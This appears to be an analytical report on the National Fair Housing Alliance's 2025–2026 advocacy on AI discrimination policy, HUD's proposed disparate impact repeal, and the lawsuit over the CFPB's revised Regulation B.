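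Complying with antidiscrimination law would not be an excuse under the FTC's proposed policy, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026). Suppose a screening company adjusts its score to reject fewer Black applicants because state law requires it, and a landlord buys the score expecting the best available prediction of unpaid rent. On the FTC's theory, the company has misled the landlord unless it clearly and repeatedly disclosed that the system puts another objective first.

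The FTC used Colorado's AI law as its example and said that federal law would preempt such a law wherever the two conflicted. Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that Colorado had repealed its ban on algorithmic discrimination by then.

Part of the FTC's position is sensible. In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, Sayyed (2026) objects to other parts of the proposal but supports the principle that people who rely on AI for important decisions should know if it pursues goals they wouldn't expect. A landlord who pays for a prediction has a fair interest in knowing that the vendor gave up some accuracy.

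NFHA (2026) and the Center for Responsible Lending asked the FTC on July 31 to withdraw the proposal. To prove deception, the FTC must show that a statement or omission is misleading, judged by what a reasonable consumer would expect, and that it matters to the consumer's choices. NFHA disputes the FTC's account of what consumers expect.

The FTC relied on a finding that people accept AI outputs without further fact-checking more than 90 percent of the time. NFHA traced the figure to a study by the AI company Anthropic, which covered one week of conversations on one system. The researchers could see only whether users questioned an answer within the same conversation, and they warned that people may check answers elsewhere. NFHA is right that this is weak support for a national policy.

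NFHA's own evidence is mixed. It cites a 2025 YouGov survey in which only 5 percent of respondents had a lot of trust in AI's information and recommendations, and 26 percent had some. It also cites a poll by the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a frequent ally, in which 75 percent of adults supported making companies prove that AI used for jobs, loans and housing does not discriminate. Supporting such a rule doesn't mean that people expect AI products to follow it already. In an Ipsos poll that NFHA also cites, only 37 percent of Americans trusted AI not to discriminate, which suggests that many people don't assume anyone has corrected the bias.

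NFHA is more convincing on preemption. It quotes *Gardner v. StarKist* (2019), in which a federal court in California wrote that state bans on deceptive practices are preempted only if they conflict with "an express FTC rule." A policy statement is not such a rule. NFHA also points to 2004 guidance in which federal bank regulators treated the FTC Act and fair lending laws as operating side by side.

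The FTC's disclosure option weakens its case further. If a company can satisfy the FTC by disclosing an adjustment, it can obey both federal and state law. The FTC would then have to argue that the state law obstructs Congress's purpose in passing the FTC Act, which contains nothing about AI.

NFHA did not argue that companies can switch to less discriminatory algorithms without reducing accuracy, though its own work supports this argument. Its March 2025 letter defined such algorithms as equal in accuracy to the models they replace.

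Groups outside the civil rights field also opposed the proposal. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) wanted it withdrawn entirely. Beaudet, writing for the industry group The Digital Chamber, said that treating bias mitigation as potentially deceptive does not match how companies build and test AI. The group's members already test for bias to comply with federal and state law.

### Surveillance pricing

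The FTC had proposed a policy on surveillance pricing, which means using personal data to decide what to charge a particular customer. On September 25, NFHA and the Leadership Conference led 27 organizations in asking the agency to go further and ban the practice under Section 5. If the FTC did not ban it, according to NFHA's *Comment Letters*, the groups wanted companies to explain each price and the data behind it, and to let customers challenge it. They also said that joining a loyalty program should not count as consent, and that a company should measure a personal "discount" against what other people are paying at the time, not against its list price.

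In July, NFHA had accused the FTC of stretching Section 5 of the FTC Act, and it was now asking the agency to use the same section ambitiously. The positions are compatible because Section 5 covers unfair practices as well as deceptive ones and a pricing ban need not override state law. Still, the FTC would have to show that the harm to consumers outweighs the benefits, and some personalized prices are discounts for people who would otherwise not buy. NFHA's narrower requests therefore look easier to defend.

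### Testing language models for discrimination

NFHA has also tried to influence how developers test AI. After the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) drafted voluntary guidance on evaluating language models, NFHA tried out the draft by asking several models to recommend homes to potential buyers. It checked for steering, which means directing people toward or away from neighborhoods because of race.

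NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), sent on March 31 with 17 other groups, reported that the most important choice was the initial one of what to measure. A well-run test can miss discrimination if it wasn't designed to look for it. People checking the raw data also found invented content and faulty prompts that the automated scoring had missed. The letter gives no figures on how often the models steered buyers, so it provides evidence about testing methods but not about the models' bias.

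NFHA asked NIST to recommend tests for disparate treatment and disparate impact in high-stakes uses of AI. A disparate treatment test would give a model requests that differ only in, for example, the buyer's race, and compare the answers. A disparate impact test would compare results across groups. NFHA also wanted public benchmarks for housing and lending, and monitoring after release.

In August, NIST published a broader draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). In its October 6 comment, NFHA praised the structure but asked for methods for finding unknown risks as well as known ones. It also wanted the people an AI system affects to help decide what results are acceptable. Because NIST's guidance is voluntary, it would not require landlords or lenders to run these tests even if NIST accepted every request.

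### The turn to the states

NFHA addressed all of its AI priorities for 2025 and 2026 to Congress and federal agencies. By July 2025, Rice was calling the states "essential laboratories." By November 2026, NFHA's *Resource Center* listed practical tools from a webinar titled "Where States Lead."

The most useful state support so far may be the September 2026 guidance in which 14 attorneys general promised to keep enforcing civil rights law. It covers housing, lending, employment, education and healthcare, and NFHA praised its practical advice. However, guidance creates no new rights, and a later attorney general can withdraw it. Far fewer attorneys general signed it than the 40 who opposed the moratorium. Many states want to keep their power to regulate AI but may not use it as NFHA would like.

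### What NFHA asks for, and what exists

NFHA's October 2025 letter contains its fullest list of requests. NFHA asks for independent bias audits before and after companies deploy high-stakes systems. The results would be public and broken down by protected group, and any problems found would have to be fixed. NFHA also asks for enforceable standards for transparency and explanation, and for human oversight in proportion to the risk. Some of these requirements already exist, though mostly outside housing.

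| Request | Closest existing measure |
|---|---|
| Independent bias audits with published results | New York City has required them for automated hiring tools since 2023 |
| Impact assessments and human oversight | M-25-21 requires them for high-impact federal uses; the European Union's AI Act includes human oversight for high-risk systems |
| Explanations of decisions | ECOA already entitles rejected credit applicants to the reasons |
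| Keeping the federal AI Safety Institute | It survives within NIST as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| Restoring HUD's withdrawn guidance | None; HUD published a formal notice of withdrawal in 2026 |

Colorado's law came closer than any of these to what NFHA wants for housing and lending. Its repeal suggests that the states are a less secure alternative than NFHA's statements imply.

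The AI Civil Rights Act, which Senator Edward Markey first introduced in 2024, would require independent audits and let individuals sue, but Congress has not passed it. Cruz's SANDBOX Act of 2025 would let AI companies apply for waivers from federal regulations while they test products. In its priorities, NFHA already opposes such a "sandbox," arguing that it lets developers experiment on consumers without liability, and also opposes any ban on disparate impact. NFHA would probably oppose a national AI law that included a sandbox or such a ban, even if the law also required audits.

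## How has NFHA fought the disparate impact changes in rulemaking and in court?

Two agencies have moved to remove disparate impact from their regulations, though Congress has not banned it. In January 2026, HUD proposed deleting its rule without replacing it. The CFPB went further in April, rewriting Regulation B to state that ECOA does not cover disparate impact. NFHA filed comments against both changes and has sued over the CFPB's.

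### HUD's proposal to delete its rule

HUD (2026) published its proposal on January 14. It would remove the section containing the three-step test, along with a sentence saying that a practice's effects can establish discrimination without proof of intent. Courts would decide how disparate impact works under the Fair Housing Act.

HUD's first reason for the repeal is Order 14281. HUD once defended the rule as a source of clarity, but now says that case law keeps developing and the rule is out of date. It adds that courts owe its interpretation no deference after *Loper Bright*, so a judge could reject the test that landlords and lenders had been following. HUD concludes that the repeal would not change anyone's rights or obligations.

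This argument has some merit. HUD has issued three final rules on disparate impact since 2013, and the second and third each undid the one before. Companies have to read the cases anyway to know what a court will require.

On February 13, NFHA set out its objections in *Comments on HUD's Implementation of the Fair Housing Act's Disparate Impact Standard* (2026), which more than 160 others signed. NFHA mainly argues that HUD's stated reason, leaving the standard to the courts, is a pretext. If that were HUD's only aim, it would keep investigating complaints under the courts' standard, but it had already told its staff to stop. Five days after the proposal, Secretary Turner wrote in *National Review* that HUD was "defanging" disparate impact. Later that month, HUD closed an investigation of the Texas General Land Office and cited the proposal when announcing the closure.

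Turner's article could matter in court because it is unusually direct evidence that the government's stated reason does not match what officials actually did. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the government's reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because of the same kind of mismatch.

HUD's claim that the repeal changes nothing is also hard to accept. If neither side in a HUD case chooses to go to court, an administrative law judge inside HUD hears it, and those judges generally have to follow HUD's rules. Investigators use the rule too. Without it, their main instructions would be a September 2025 memo that prioritizes intentional discrimination and, according to NFHA, dismisses challenges to local zoning as "novel and tenuous." A federal appeals court upheld such a challenge against Black Jack, Missouri, in 1974.

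NFHA responds that judges may still learn from an agency's experience after *Loper Bright*. In October 2024, a federal appeals court reversed a lower court for failing to consider HUD's interpretation of the Fair Housing Act. NFHA also points out that HUD is keeping nearly all its other Fair Housing Act regulations, which get no more deference than the disparate impact rule.

However, NFHA overstates its case when it argues that Congress requires HUD to issue rules interpreting the Act. Under the provision it cites, the Secretary "may make rules." HUD can probably repeal the disparate impact rule if it gives an honest and adequate explanation.

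NFHA's simplest objection is that the comment period was too short. HUD allowed 30 days, although its own policy calls for 60, and said it had already reviewed about 56,000 comments on earlier versions. NFHA replies that a spending law enacted in February 2026 requires HUD to allow at least 60 days. The government could argue that the law does not apply to a comment period that opened in January. HUD could have avoided this question by granting the extension civil rights groups requested.

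HUD does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December 2026. If it hasn't, the 2023 rule is still in the regulations, though HUD isn't enforcing it, and NFHA has no repeal to challenge in court. NFHA also commented on a separate HUD proposal on Title VI. A repeal there could do more damage, because private individuals cannot bring disparate impact claims under Title VI.

### The CFPB's new Regulation B

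The CFPB proposed its own interpretation of ECOA on November 13, 2025, and adopted it unchanged on April 22, 2026, effective July 21. It considered just deleting its disparate impact provisions, as HUD proposed to do, but decided against it.

One of the rule's three changes concerns special purpose credit programs, which ECOA expressly permits. These programs lend to groups that have trouble getting credit on ordinary terms.

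| Subject | Before | Since July 21, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact | Regulation B recognized an effects test | No effects test; a neutral criterion violates ECOA only if a lender uses it as an intentional proxy |
| Discouraging applicants | The ban covered acts and practices, including a lender's choice of where to advertise | The ban covers only words and images that a lender knows or should know would signal rejection or worse terms |
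| Special purpose credit programs at for-profit lenders | A program could serve a racial group, or women, whose members would probably be refused credit or offered worse terms | No program may use race, color, national origin or sex; for other traits, the lender must show that each borrower would otherwise get no credit because of the trait |

The second change may matter most for online lending. An advertising system can show a loan offer to only some people, and those it leaves out see no words or images that could discourage them. NFHA's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) quotes the CFPB as accepting that "certain groups of consumers may be excluded from advertising campaigns."

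In its defense, the CFPB argues that encouraging one group does not automatically tell everyone else they will be rejected, and that the old ban chilled lenders' speech. The first point is true of a Spanish-language advertisement but much less convincing for a lender that advertises and opens branches only in white neighborhoods. The CFPB also had recent evidence of discouragement from a November 2024 study, in which it and the Justice Department sent matched pairs of Black and white testers to banks to ask about small business loans. The Black testers received less encouragement to apply. NFHA has also filed an amicus brief in *CFPB v. Townstone Financial*, in which an appeals court held in 2024 that ECOA protects people who have not yet applied.

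The limits on special purpose programs affect a modest but growing business. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought about 57,000 loans made through these programs from 2022 to 2024. Nonprofit lenders can continue their programs under the old terms. The CFPB has since withdrawn a 2020 advisory on how lenders can set up these programs, calling it outdated, according to Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines*.

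### Does ECOA cover disparate impact?

The CFPB's argument begins with ECOA's text. When the Supreme Court has read a civil rights law to cover disparate impact, it has usually relied on language about results, such as "otherwise make unavailable" in the Fair Housing Act. ECOA bars a creditor from discriminating "on the basis of" race, which seems to refer to the creditor's reasons. Title VI has similar wording ("on the ground of"), and the Court reads it as banning only intentional discrimination. The CFPB concludes that the text settles the matter and that it need not consider the statute's purpose. It discounts decades of contrary agency statements because they relied on legislative history.

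The CFPB also says fear of liability may stop lenders from adopting policies that would expand credit and may push them to balance their results by race, which could violate the Constitution. The plaintiffs say the CFPB gave no example of either happening in the 50 years the effects test was in force.

NFHA and its co-plaintiffs make a weak textual argument and a better historical one. They argue that ECOA's wording, "on the basis of," refers to effects because *Griggs* used it too. The phrase appears there in the Court's own description of the law, but the part of Title VII usually cited as the textual source of disparate impact refers to practices that "adversely affect" a worker. Their stronger textual point is that ECOA and the Fair Housing Act's section on real estate loans both use the verb "discriminate."

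The history favors them more clearly. A Senate report on the 1976 version of ECOA cited *Griggs*, and the Federal Reserve, which then wrote Regulation B, adopted the effects test the following year. The Justice Department, HUD and the bank regulators endorsed the test in 1994. Congress amended ECOA several times without removing it, and bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited the law to intentional discrimination failed. The early regulation is better evidence than the failed bills, which are poor evidence because Congress can drop a bill for many reasons. In *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court ended deference to agencies' readings of statutes, but it also said that a reading deserves particular respect when it dates from around the time of the statute and has stayed consistent.

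A judge who considers only ECOA's text will probably side with the CFPB, while one who reads the law as Congress and its first regulator understood it in the 1970s will probably side with NFHA. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) says ECOA lacks the typical language for disparate impact claims and that the Supreme Court's conservative majority may well reject them.

The plaintiffs have a stronger argument on special purpose credit programs. ECOA allows for-profit lenders to offer them "to meet special social needs," under standards that the CFPB sets. The CFPB says Congress was concerned with people who would "effectively be denied credit" without a program, and that no credit market excludes people by race or sex today. Its account of Congress's concern comes from two committee reports, the kind of evidence it had set aside when interpreting the ban on discrimination. The CFPB's power to set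 standards also does not obviously allow it to set standards that no program can meet. To run a program under the new rule, a lender would more or less have to declare that it would otherwise illegally refuse people credit.

### The 64,500 comments

NFHA also argues that the public rejected the rule. RAIL used four large language models to analyze more than 64,500 comments on the CFPB's proposal. Of the unique comments, 96 percent opposed removing disparate impact, 96 percent opposed narrowing the discouragement ban, and 93 percent opposed limiting special purpose programs, according to NFHA's *National Fair Housing Alliance Sues CFPB and Acting Director Vought* (2026).

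Counting only unique comments is sensible, because campaigns often send thousands of copies of one letter. But NFHA announced the result on the day it sued, without naming the four models or saying how many comments were unique. It also did not say how it combined the models' answers or whether anyone checked a sample by hand. Four models can make the same mistake, such as counting a comment that criticizes one part of the proposal as opposition to all of it.

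The claim that most comments were opposed is still believable, since NFHA (2026) noted in April that the CFPB itself acknowledged this. The exact percentages are less reliable because NFHA is a party to the case and had organized a comment from 78 civil rights groups.

An agency may adopt a rule that nearly every commenter dislikes, as long as it answers the significant points they raise. A few substantive comments can therefore matter more in court than thousands of short ones. Industry comments may help the plaintiffs most. The Innovation Council, whose members include the lender Upstart and the payments company Block, called disparate impact part of a "pro-innovation framework."

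According to the plaintiffs, the Consumer Bankers Association and the US Chamber of Commerce raised a different worry, that the CFPB would treat it as intentional discrimination if lenders kept voluntarily looking for fairer policies. The CFPB did not assure them that it wouldn't. This is a problem for mortgage lenders because the Fair Housing Act still exposes them to disparate impact claims.

### NFHA v. CFPB

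NFHA sued on May 27, 2026, in the federal district court in Washington (No. 1:26-cv-01820). NFHA and Rise Economy, a California nonprofit that works to expand credit in low-income communities, were the first consumer groups to challenge the rule, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Consumer Advocacy Groups and Other Plaintiffs Challenge CFPB's Regulation B* (2026). The other plaintiffs are the companies BLDS, which does statistical analysis for lenders, and SolasAI, which sells software that looks for bias in credit models and suggests alternatives. The plaintiffs' lawyers include Relman Colfax, the firm where Best and Hayes work. The plaintiffs amended their complaint in August.

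The original complaint has six counts. In some of them, the plaintiffs argue that the rule contradicts ECOA or exceeds the CFPB's powers. For instance, the CFPB declared that certain statements, such as a lender's support for local police, can never count as discouragement. The plaintiffs say that only a judge or jury can decide what a statement means in context.

Other counts rely on the Administrative Procedure Act and challenge how the CFPB made its decision. The plaintiffs say the agency speculated about the benefits and dismissed the costs. They say it argued both that consumers would lose little, because the Fair Housing Act and other laws still protect them, and that lenders would gain a great deal of freedom. Both claims can't be entirely true for mortgage lending, but they can be for car loans and credit cards, which the Fair Housing Act generally does not cover.

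The plaintiffs also object that the CFPB allowed only 32 days for comments, over Thanksgiving, and never convened the small business panel that federal law requires for rules with a significant effect on small businesses. The CFPB certified that the rule would have no such effect, but the plaintiffs call that certification "devoid of any facts."

A court could strike down the rule on these procedural claims without deciding what ECOA means, and the CFPB could then try again with a better explanation. The claims may also be of little help in defending disparate impact. If a judge agrees that ECOA forbids only intentional discrimination, the CFPB could not keep the effects test, even with strong evidence of its benefits.

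#### The acting director

In the last count, the plaintiffs challenge the authority of Russell Vought, who signed both the proposal and the final rule as acting director. The Federal Vacancies Reform Act lets a president fill a post temporarily when its holder "dies, resigns, or is otherwise unable to perform" the job. Trump had fired the previous director, Rohit Chopra. The plaintiffs argue that the Act does not list firing, so Vought never held the post lawfully. The government can respond that a fired official is unable to do the job.

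ABA Banking Journal reported in August that Mark Paoletta became acting director after Vought's term expired. The objection still applies because Vought had already signed the rule. But a victory on this count alone might not last, because a lawfully appointed director could adopt the same rule.

#### Who has been harmed?

A federal court will hear the case only if a plaintiff has standing, which requires a concrete injury that the rule caused and a ruling could remedy. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an organization cannot create standing by spending money to oppose a policy.

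NFHA therefore argues that the rule damages services it already provides. Lenders consult NFHA about their models and use its FairLens platform to test the models for disparities and compare ways to reduce those disparities. NFHA says they now have less reason to do so. It has also helped lenders design special purpose programs and supported more than 100 loans with grants, and it says demand for one of its partnerships has disappeared. NFHA exaggerates when it claims that the rule makes RAIL's auditing framework effectively "obsolete", since mortgage lenders can still face disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act.

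The companies' injury is lost business, which is easier to prove than a nonprofit's claim that its mission has become harder. BLDS and SolasAI both say clients have cut spending on their services. SolasAI adds that other customers paused contract talks and that it had to delay raising capital. The government could still reply that lenders made those choices, or that Congress passed ECOA to protect borrowers, not the consultants who advise banks.

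The companies earn money from lenders' fear of liability, which fits the complaint that disparate impact mainly produces compliance costs. Their losses also support NFHA's prediction that lenders will test less without the rule, though so far the evidence is the plaintiffs' own account.

#### No request for an early injunction

The plaintiffs filed almost two months before the rule took effect but did not ask for a preliminary injunction, which could have kept the old Regulation B in place during the case. Consumer Finance Monitor found the omission noteworthy. The plaintiffs may have decided against it because they would have had to show irreparable harm and a likelihood of winning, and an early loss on ECOA's text would have hurt them.

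A drawback of this choice is that ECOA protects creditors who follow an official CFPB rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down. A lender that relies on the new Regulation B today may therefore be safe from ECOA claims over loans it makes under the rule, however the case ends.

Judge Beryl Howell is to decide the case from the CFPB's written record, without a trial. The plaintiffs' main brief was due on September 29 and the CFPB's on November 10. The plaintiffs' reply is due on December 22 and the CFPB's last brief on January 12, 2027, so a decision before then is unlikely. The losing side will probably appeal.

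A second case could produce a conflicting decision. On October 29, the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers challenged the same three changes in federal court in Massachusetts (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). That court blocked HUD's disparate impact rule in 2020.

### The suits over fair housing grants

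In 2025, NFHA and the Tennessee Fair Housing Council sued HUD over withheld grants for fair housing groups. The Massachusetts Fair Housing Center and other local groups sued separately over terminated grants. Private groups handle most housing discrimination complaints, so disparate impact claims are harder for renters to bring if the local group has closed or cut its staff. HUD has also warned state and local agencies that they could lose their certification if their laws grant rights the Fair Housing Act does not. The effect on complaints is becoming harder to measure because HUD and the Justice Department refused to share their 2025 data with NFHA, the first refusal since its annual reports began in 1996.
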